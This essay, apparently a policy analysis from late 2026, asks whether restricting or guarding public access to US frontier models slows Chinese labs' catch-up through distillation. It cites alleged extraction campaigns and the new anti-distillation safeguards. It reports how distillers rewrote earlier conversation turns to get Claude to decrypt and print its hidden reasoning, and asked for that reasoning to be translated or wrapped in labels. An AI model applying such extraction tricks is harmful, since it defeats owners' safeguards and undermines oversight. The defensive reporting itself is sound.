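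US export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips or the equipment for making them. Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would also provide much less computing power per gigabyte.

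Some Chinese companies report substantial progress on domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham set out to check this claim against public engineering data. If the claim is true, Chinese labs can train very large models without Nvidia. They might still be unable to reach the frontier that way, because parameter count is a poor measure of ability and American labs could run many more experiments in the same time.

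The computing gap matters to the dispute over access because experiments are the main alternative to learning from someone else's model. A lab that cannot study a stronger model's answers has to test for itself which training data and methods work, and each test uses chips. Chinese labs have a tenth of the world's recent capacity, so they can run fewer tests. If computing power alone decided progress, the US lead would probably be much longer than four to eight months. Efficient engineering and published research must account for some of the difference, and distillation may account for some too. The more distillation contributes, the more Chinese labs stand to lose if American companies close off access.

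## How access to a US model helps a rival build its own

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. American labs routinely distill their own models. For example, Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner (2026) said in April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Academics distill commercial models too, and companies mostly tolerate it unless the result competes with them. The dispute with China concerns labs that distill a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms.

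### From questions to a trained student

The lab first chooses questions that exercise a skill its own model lacks, preferably ones whose answers a computer can check. It sends the questions to the teacher and saves the replies, with as much of the reasoning as it can get. It then throws out replies that are wrong, repetitive or badly formatted. Finally, it trains the student to produce the remaining replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

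That last step adjusts the student's parameters to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

Here t ranges over the positions in the reply, and v ranges over every token that could come next. At position t, the teacher gives token v the probability qₜ(v), and the student gives it pₜ(v). The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

The teacher's owner can read all of its probabilities, but a customer of a closed model generally sees only text, so q becomes 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. The loss then depends only on the probability the student gives to the teacher's tokens, and it falls as that probability rises. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a 50% chance, and 0.11 if the student gives it a 90% chance.

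Training a student model on a teacher's text alone omits the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible words. Suppose the teacher would continue a solution with "therefore" 60% of the time and "so" 30% of the time. Training on those probabilities teaches the student that both words are fine, while training on one reply teaches it to favor whichever word came up. A lab can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question many times, but it pays for each reply. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, therefore calls training on API replies "synthetic data" and reserves "distillation", in its technical sense, for matching probabilities.

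### A worked example from Shanghai

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI hid that reasoning from users and showed only a summary. Two months later, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) described how a team mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had distilled o1 anyway.

They started with olympiad-level mathematics problems and removed any that required a picture or a proof, or that lacked a clear numerical answer. They then prompted the teacher to write long solutions. For one experiment, they picked about 5,000 solutions in which the model reconsidered or corrected itself, and had another OpenAI model translate them into Chinese. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in both languages, to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

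Three experts then graded the model's answers to 100 general questions on a scale of 0 to 100. The average rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other half, although the training examples were all mathematics. The model's knowledge of facts did not improve, and its score on one Chinese test of general facts fell from 69 to 63, partly because it had begun to make up results for web searches it could not run.

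The paper's better-known result comes from a separate run, in which the team trained a mathematical version of Qwen on tens of thousands of distilled solutions. That student solved 13 of 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), against 12 for o1-preview. However, the teacher was probably o1-mini rather than o1-preview, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) pointed out, and o1-mini solved 21. The comparison also omits the mathematical Qwen's score before distillation, so it can't show how much distillation raised the score.

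Even if each of the 5,000 solutions in the first experiment ran to 10,000 tokens, all 50 million tokens would have cost only $2,500 at the price Anthropic charged for Fable 5 in June 2026. A usage limit strict enough to prevent an experiment of that size would also block many ordinary programmers.

### What the student gets

A student model can learn whatever the teacher model's answers show, including how to break a problem into parts, when to check a step, and which tool to call next in a long programming job. It also picks up mannerisms. Some Chinese models have identified themselves to users as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text.

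A rival can also use a US model to grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a written rubric. A lab can use such scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Labs also used Claude to generate tens of thousands of new tasks for this training.

Distillation does not give a lab the teacher's weights, the developer's training methods, which Toner groups under "algorithmic secrets", or the developer's chips. The lab still needs a capable model of its own to start from and enough computing power to train it. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, which examples bought from an American company can't replace, and Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the computing power.

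### How much of the teacher's advantage survives

The share of the teacher model's advantage that a student model acquires through distillation is the student's gain divided by the original gap between their scores. Calculating it requires the teacher's score and the student's scores before and after distillation, but published results often leave out one of the three.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collected the scores of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and of four Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from it. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test with four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The last column shows each distilled model's score above guessing as a share of R1's.

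| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | GPQA above guessing, relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 80% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 73% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 52% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 19% |

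Even the smallest Qwen model trained on R1's outputs did well on MATH, a set of competition problems, but scores on science questions fell quickly as the models got smaller. These scores are upper limits on what R1 contributed, because the Qwen models could already answer some of the questions before that training. But small models may be a poor guide to what DeepSeek or Moonshot could gain, because their own models have a trillion parameters or more and ample capacity to learn from another model.

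*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much more a student model learns when it is trained on a teacher model's working as well as its final answers. The student was a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score on grade-school word problems from 0.8% to 3.4%, while training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The worked solutions helped far less on the harder MATH problems, where the student scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11% from answers alone. The starting score of 0.8% on the word problems suggests that the student was also learning how to set out an answer, so part of its gain there is probably not new mathematical ability.

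In the same experiment, the student learned less from summaries of the teacher's reasoning than from the full text, but the summaries still helped. Hiding the reasoning, one of the milder access restrictions, therefore makes each reply less useful to a rival, though still of some use.

Long tasks are harder to teach by imitation. A student model trained only on the teacher's path through a website has no example of what to do after its own first wrong click, and one mistake leads to others. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites a result from 2011 that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the teacher corrects the student in the situations the student reaches, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, which could make a very large difference over a task of 100 steps.

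*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured something close to this with a nine-billion-parameter student model and a teacher that supplied only text. The student consulted the teacher during training and took the final test alone. Its success rate was 52.1% when it had no teacher and learned from its own verified successes, 55.4% when it imitated the teacher's replies, and 59.8% when it learned from its own attempts in light of the teacher's advice. The teacher therefore added about three points with imitation and eight with the better method. The better method needs a teacher that answers throughout training, which a lab whose accounts keep getting banned may struggle to arrange.

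### Whether the best model is the best teacher

Withholding the strongest model would hurt rivals a lot if no weaker model made a good teacher. The evidence on this is mixed. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral, reports that a weaker teacher beat a much stronger one during pretraining, the first and longest stage, while the stronger teacher was better in the later stages. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) paired one student with 24 teachers and found that even teachers smaller than the student could help, provided the training gave their outputs the right weight. Both pretraining experiments used the teacher's probabilities, which an API customer doesn't have.

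In a setup closer to the Chinese labs' situation, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) trained student models on written reasoning from Qwen models with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. The larger teacher had no consistent advantage on some logic tasks, and some students performed worse after distillation than before. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students with under a billion parameters were trained to summarize and classify articles. The student of the largest teacher classified best, but a student of a much smaller reasoning model wrote better summaries. That student's summaries scored 75.1, compared with 88.6 for its teacher's.

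MiniMax apparently cared about having the newest teacher model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at long programming jobs, which Lambert thought no other model quite matched at the time. For a skill that many models have, such as school mathematics, a lab can use almost any of them as the teacher, including open-weight ones.

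### The scale of the alleged campaigns

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it disclosed in February 2026 to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced them through network addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, attributing 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, dates that activity from April 22 to June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. The activity ended four days before the release of Fable 5, so it could not have drawn on that model. The report puts the total for all four companies at at least 44.8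 million exchanges.

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a letter that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google also reported attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities. All the accusers compete with the companies they accuse, but three of them reported the same pattern. Each could count only the traffic it detected.

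The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much a lab gained. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns a combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an American model with openly documented training, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. On that estimate, the two labs had enough to improve their models meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, perhaps the work of a small team that most of the company knew nothing about.

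Even 400 billion tokens would cost only $20 million at Fable 5's launch price. Chinese labs often have money but can't buy enough good chips. When they pay for a model's answers, the computation runs on someone else's chips, so access to an American model is in effect a way to rent American computing power.

### The Chinese reply

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is standard practice and that Americans call it theft only when Chinese companies do it. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on the outputs of GPT models. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

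The other example in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. Outside developers noticed an internal label that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a Cursor co-founder then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on that model. Hsiao reports that other prominent American developers have released products based on Chinese open models.

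Cursor started from Moonshot's weights, which gave it more than any lab gets by training on Claude's outputs. But Moonshot had published those weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's outputs. The Chinese reply makes a strong case that distillation is a normal technique, but it is weak on whether the labs had permission. Permission doesn't matter for the length of the US lead, because training on Claude's answers improves a model just as much if the lab obtained them under a false name.

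Fudan also argues that distillation could not have supplied the designs that make Chinese models cheap to run, such as DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts with less computation. That is right, because a teacher model's answers do not contain those designs. But the article concedes that American countermeasures could temporarily leave Chinese labs short of high-quality synthetic data.

### What else public access provides

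A rival's engineers can use a public US model to write code, find bugs and plan experiments. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists this kind of help separately from distillation among the things Chinese developers derive from the United States. It could become more valuable than distillation as models do more of the work of AI research. It would also be harder to detect, because a Chinese engineer debugging a training program looks much like any other engineer doing the same.

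Labs also use strong models to clean up and rewrite data they already have, which Lambert thinks accounts for most distillation. In these cases the new model is trained on tidier versions of existing documents, not on the stronger model's solutions to hard problems.

A public model also shows rivals what is possible and lets them compare their own models with it, task by task, to find out where they are behind. Limiting release to vetted users removes only part of this benefit. Chinese labs could not test Mythos Preview in April, but they could read that it existed and was unusually good at finding software flaws.

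### Routes that need no access

Chinese labs have other ways to improve, and several of them would survive a complete shutdown of public access.

Published research is one way rivals can learn how to build a model. Other labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had disclosed little about how it worked. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI cites both cases but doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, since American labs can copy Chinese ideas too.

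Chinese labs also learn from one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the Chinese industry who said that each open release from DeepSeek gives other labs a near-frontier base model, and that those labs close the remaining gap with their own further training. Some described this as a more efficient way to copy homework than distillation.

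Chinese labs still run their own experiments, even though they are expensive. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they prepared to sell shares in early 2026. Both spent less than half of their research computing on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute*. A lab that could copy frontier models should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its computing on the final run. MiniMax's share was higher, as expected, but Z.ai's wasn't.

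Human experts can supply the examples that a teacher model would otherwise provide. American labs pay companies such as Surge and Mercor for solutions written by scientists, programmers and doctors. China has the experts but so far lacks an industry that supplies their work to labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that one team said it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the data too poor to be worth the time. The article predicts that the market will fill that gap, since the business needs little capital or technology.

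Chinese labs have gained access to chips abroad by renting computing power in other countries and carrying training data to data centers in Southeast Asia. In February, a senior US official also alleged that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Just Security.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, and Toner observed that a valuable training method may fit into a sentence. US labs probably hire more researchers from Chinese labs than the reverse, because junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, while their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000.

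The remaining way for a rival to get US technology is to steal it. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files, mostly about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor. Rules about who may use a public model would not have prevented any of these incidents.

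### Estimates of distillation's share

Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there is strong evidence that Chinese labs use distillation, which lets them speed up or skip some phases of development. But she thought distillation was probably not the only or even the main reason they keep up, and considered several other factors at least as important. She advised against measures aimed at distillation alone because they might make American products harder to use or draw attention away from hacking and insider theft.

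Even a factor that Toner considers secondary can account for some months of a lead that is only four to eight months long. She also said that it is not clear from public information how large the role is, and nobody has published a credible percentage.

Epoch AI has come closest to a numerical estimate, guessing that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. That would reduce a tenfold computing disadvantage but not eliminate it. Epoch based its guess on Olmo 3, OpenAI's smaller models and the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and called the evidence patchy. Some of it concerns companies distilling their own models, with full access to the original.

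Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning has made distillation less important. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a teacher model's examples mostly help a model get started, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without such examples, though less efficiently and with some odd behavior.

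How much a rival gains from borrowed solutions depends on the task. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts learns little from nearly all of its practice. If, hypothetically, a few thousand borrowed solutions raised that rate to one in ten, the same computing power would yield a thousand times as many successes to learn from. The Zyphra researcher replies that getting a first success is rarely the main obstacle, and that building varied tasks and reliable checkers is harder. That seems right for programming and mathematics, where Chinese models already succeed often, but it is less convincing for subjects where they still mostly fail.

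Lambert made a similar distinction in August in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He expected distillation to help most when a lab enters a new field, such as the research-level physics problems on which American models were far ahead, and to matter less overall as practice takes up more of training. He also thought distillation from Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released only 37 days after Fable 5. Developers of later Chinese models would have had time to use Fable 5's outputs in training.

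Labs may also differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected argued that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distill because they lack data, while labs inside large technology groups can draw on their parents' businesses. On that view, a cutoff would be a temporary setback, mainly for the independents. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba complicates this, because Alibaba has an enormous business of its own to draw on and allegedly ran the largest campaign Anthropic has reported.

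## The argument that restriction would slow Chinese catch-up

The case for restricting access in order to protect the US lead has four premises:

1. A longer lead is worth having.
2. Chinese labs depend on American models to stay as close as they are.
3. A restriction would take away much of that help.
4. The labs could replace what they lost only slowly.

Someone can accept all four and still expect a small effect, because each may hold only in part, and the reductions multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese labs would be six months further behind without any help from American models. If a restriction removes half of that help, and the labs make up a third of the loss in other ways, the American lead grows by two months.

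The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026 that describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese labs trail by a few months and win much of the world market with cheap models that are good enough. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends largely on whether Washington stops Chinese labs from getting computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centers, and from distilling American models or using them as research assistants.

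Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months is for closing both channels, and the company gives no separate figure for models. It calls chips the most important ingredient of AI, so it presumably expects much of the gain to come from them.

Anthropic also has money at stake in nearly every recommendation. It asks for help stopping labs that copy its product and undercut its prices, and for a government campaign to sell American AI abroad. That is a reason to look for support for its argument from people who don't sell models.

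*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), an August article on the national security site War on the Rocks, gives this argument some support. Fedasiuk wanted Washington to be ready to sanction Chinese labs that use large-scale fraud to extract American models' abilities. But he gave distillation much less credit for Chinese progress than Anthropic did, and he opposed any attempt to ban the technique itself.

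### What a longer lead would buy

Anthropic's best example is its own Mythos Preview, which helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. On this account, a longer lead gives defenders more time to patch their software.

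The paper adds that a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also says Chinese models have weaker safeguards. When CAISI, the US government's testing center, used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

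A lead brings these benefits only if someone uses it. Firefox's developers could fix their bugs because Anthropic let them use the model. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, only Anthropic would have benefited. American companies also compete with each other. In June, OpenAI's best public model was less than a point behind Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic would have had a close competitor even if every Chinese lab had been two years behind.

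A decent reply to the second point is that Congress can slow down all the American companies at once but can't do the same to Chinese ones. A long lead would make such a law less risky, but it would not make Congress pass one.

Some people would also lose from a longer American lead. Fedasiuk cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Those companies would get worse value if DeepSeek progressed more slowly. The premise that a longer lead is worth having seems safest for hacking, where defenders have a definite use for a few extra months. It is harder to say how much a few months would help with the broader goal of having democracies set the rules for AI.

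### How much Chinese labs depend on American models

The volume of traffic is one sign of dependence. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). That is far more than the 44.8 million in its February and June accusations.

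Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's labs depend. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who described distillation as a shortcut that spares labs the cost of producing their own training data.

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding traces of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a platform for copying Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture, as 陳 reports. Kratsios and Moonshot could both be right, because a lab can build a system for copying a model and still get most of its latest model's performance from its own engineers'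 work.

Fedasiuk thinks many people in Washington would like distillation to explain more of Chinese labs' progress than it does. He accepts that it helps the labs get a model started on reasoning. But he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's agent swarms, in which many copies of a model split a job, as homegrown. He concludes that stopping distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

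Anthropic's defenders could answer, correctly, that labs don't maintain tens of thousands of false accounts for something useless. But the ByteDance researcher's remark implies that the labs could build their own data pipelines if they had to. How much they depend on American models is therefore mostly a matter of how long building those pipelines would take and how much it would cost.

### What the October safeguards took away

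Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs were already breaking a ban, and rules about who may buy had done little to stop them. During 2026, Anthropic put more effort into limiting what a buyer can extract. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 12, 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent.

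Anthropic mainly wanted to protect Claude's reasoning. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

API customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which their software sends back with each new message so that Claude can continue that reasoning. Distillers found that if they rewrote the earlier part of the conversation, they could get Claude to decrypt a block and print its contents. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. A developer can avoid the error by letting the system drop the block, but then Claude has to continue without its earlier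 reasoning.

Anthropic first applied this check to API accounts created on or after August 31, where it saw the most abuse. The check covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Several of the newer models also reject reasoning blocks created by unrelated accounts, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

Anthropic also uses filters to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language or write it between special labels. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the filter that blocked them wrongly stops fewer than one request in 1,000. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

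OpenAI reported a similar improvement on November 20. In its own tests, one kind of attack on hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026). At those rates, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per success on average, up from about two.

These are big reductions, but they don't cover every form of distillation. Anthropic's figure refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Labs can still buy ordinary answers and summaries, and the student model trained on summaries lost fewer than nine points. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it notices, so its figures would show a reduction if a distiller got better at hiding.

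The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut matters too. Lambert's upper estimate for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns was 400 billion tokens of all kinds. Cutting that by 90% would leave 40 billion, twice what Olmo 3 used for supervised fine-tuning. Cutting it by 99% would leave four billion, so a lab would have to be selective about what it requested.

Fedasiuk objects that nobody can enforce a ban on distillation, because anyone who can read a model's answers, even an honest customer, can use those answers as training data. He is right about a complete ban, but the premise only requires that restrictions remove much of what Chinese labs were getting. Making the most useful part scarce and expensive could do that.

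### The late model at Z.ai

If the safeguards deprived the labs of something they could not quickly replace, their next models should have been late or weaker than planned. The strongest evidence that this happened is a Reuters story of November 26, which ran in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

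That explanation comes from one anonymous person and covers only one late model. Z.ai did not immediately comment. GLM-5.5 was also meant to have about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai had been building on, and a model that much larger can easily run late for ordinary engineering reasons.

Still, the explanation is embarrassing for a Chinese lab, since it means admitting that the lab had been relying on its competitors' models. An insider looking for an excuse could have found a more flattering one. The timing also supports this explanation. The other obvious one, a new US rule on overseas computing, took effect only a week before the story, and existing operators had 90 days to apply for licenses. Suppliers may have reacted early, but the rule does not explain a missed November date very well.

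The delay is short so far. Z.ai hoped to finish and release the model by the end of the year, which would make it a month or two late. The safeguards would account for only part of that delay. The same source attributed any slip into 2027 to the computing rule.

In the meantime, Z.ai also had a new model to sell, GLM-5.4, which it released on November 23 using its existing base of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two or three trillion. If that is even roughly true, Z.ai got much of the improvement it wanted in the month it had planned, and the safeguards delayed its technical progress less than the release date of GLM-5.5 suggests. Independent test results for GLM-5.4 would be better evidence of the safeguards' effect than that date.

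### The delay Moonshot fears

Reuters also reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would be due around January 2027, but without foreign computing power it might not appear until mid-2027.

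That forecast is about the Commerce Department's rule, which would have the same effect even if American companies had never guarded their models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for data centers that provide Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents most of its training compute, preferably abroad. It has reportedly canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, but it has also been renting more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Losing all its overseas computing is therefore its worst case.

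KIberblick notes that all the information about the delays comes from insiders. Taken at face value, it suggests that computing power matters considerably more than access to models. The chip rule could delay Moonshot by about half a year at worst, while the safeguards explain part of a delay of a month or two at Z.ai. The comparison is loose because Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center with Chinese chips, so it may be better protected against the rule than Moonshot is.

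*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the safeguards had slowed the company's work. This person did not say how long the slowdown lasted, but described how Moonshot responded.

### When only some companies guard their models

Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models instead. The same person told Reuters that the two companies' newest models were good replacements. None of the three companies immediately commented.

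Chinese developers' move to Gemini was at least their second change of target that autumn. At the end of October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered allegations that the two labs had turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. OpenAI then improved its own safeguards. By early December, Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from Gemini, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Google DeepMind has started banning suspicious accounts and is preparing further measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026).

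This is a problem for the fourth premise. A lab could need many months to hire experts to write training data, or to discover a method by experiment, but it seems to need only weeks to point its collection software at another American company. Besides that time, it loses whatever the old teacher model did better than the new one. Gemini 4 Carbon is weaker than Fable 5.2 at software engineering, so a lab that switches from Fable to Gemini would have a worse teacher model for programming, but one still well ahead of most models.

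A safeguard's value therefore depends on what a distiller can get from the least guarded strong model. If three companies have equally good models and two guard theirs perfectly, a distiller can still get everything it wants from the third. The third company's decision to guard its model matters more than the other two decisions combined. That company also has the most new revenue to lose by doing so, because the distillers are now its customers.

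Even the first company to act against distillers has little incentive to do so. According to 许, Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. It said the industry's incentives often favor doing nothing, because defenses are expensive and distillers pay. It published its methods partly to persuade other developers and hosting companies to adopt them, and warned that attackers would otherwise move to a less guarded model. Six weeks later, Reuters reported that Moonshot had done so.

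For the same reason, a company that withdrew its model altogether would do little to slow Chinese developers if a good substitute remained on sale. If Anthropic had stopped selling Fable 5.2 in November while Google went on selling Gemini 4, Moonshot would have had much the same second-best option, and Anthropic would have lost its honest customers as well as the dishonest ones.

Government could help make safeguards common to the whole industry. Anthropic asks for a law clearly stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and for easier sharing of information about attackers among American labs and with the government. Sharing would at least keep a network of accounts banned by one company from starting again at another. It would not help with strong models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers cannot ban users' accounts or encrypt the models' reasoning.

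### Guarding access and ending it

The models stayed on public sale throughout. The check on reasoning covers models including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the cheap Haiku 5.5, all of which an ordinary business could buy through Anthropic or a cloud company. People who used Claude's own apps did not have to change anything. Developers whose software rewrites long conversations had some work to do, and the filters caught a small number of honest requests. These burdens are real but trivial compared with having no model.

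If the safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, they did so while public access continued, so the evidence supports safeguards much more directly than it supports ending access. Withdrawing Fable 5.2 could have denied Chinese labs only what the safeguards still let through, which was less than the labs were getting in the summer.

That remainder, which includes ordinary answers, summaries, the use of Claude to grade a student model's work and whatever reasoning still leaks, may be worth something. Safeguards can also fail against a new attack, whereas nobody can query a model that is not for sale. A supporter of closure could reasonably argue that even a 1% leak is too much for a model with exceptional abilities. But nobody has measured how much the remainder is worth to a Chinese lab, so the argument for taking it away rests more on caution than on evidence from the autumn.

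Fedasiuk and Anthropic, who make the main arguments for protecting the American lead, do not call for ending public access to frontier models. Fedasiuk wants penalties for fraud. Anthropic wants to restrict Chinese labs' access while selling more American AI to everyone else, and argues that locking in American systems abroad would deny Chinese companies the footholds they need. Anthropic therefore treats foreign customers as part of the American lead, which is close to the reasoning of people who warn that restrictions would drive those customers away.

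### Keeping a model for its owner's research

A second argument for closure does not depend on distillation. A company that withholds its best model can still use it to build the next one, and can give its researchers the chips that would otherwise serve customers. The lead over Chinese labs could then grow even if losing access did not slow them.

Anthropic states the premises of this argument but doesn't draw its conclusion. It expects frontier models to do more and more of the work of building their successors, and an advantage in computing power to compound as a result. It also notes that serving customers, like training, requires computing power.

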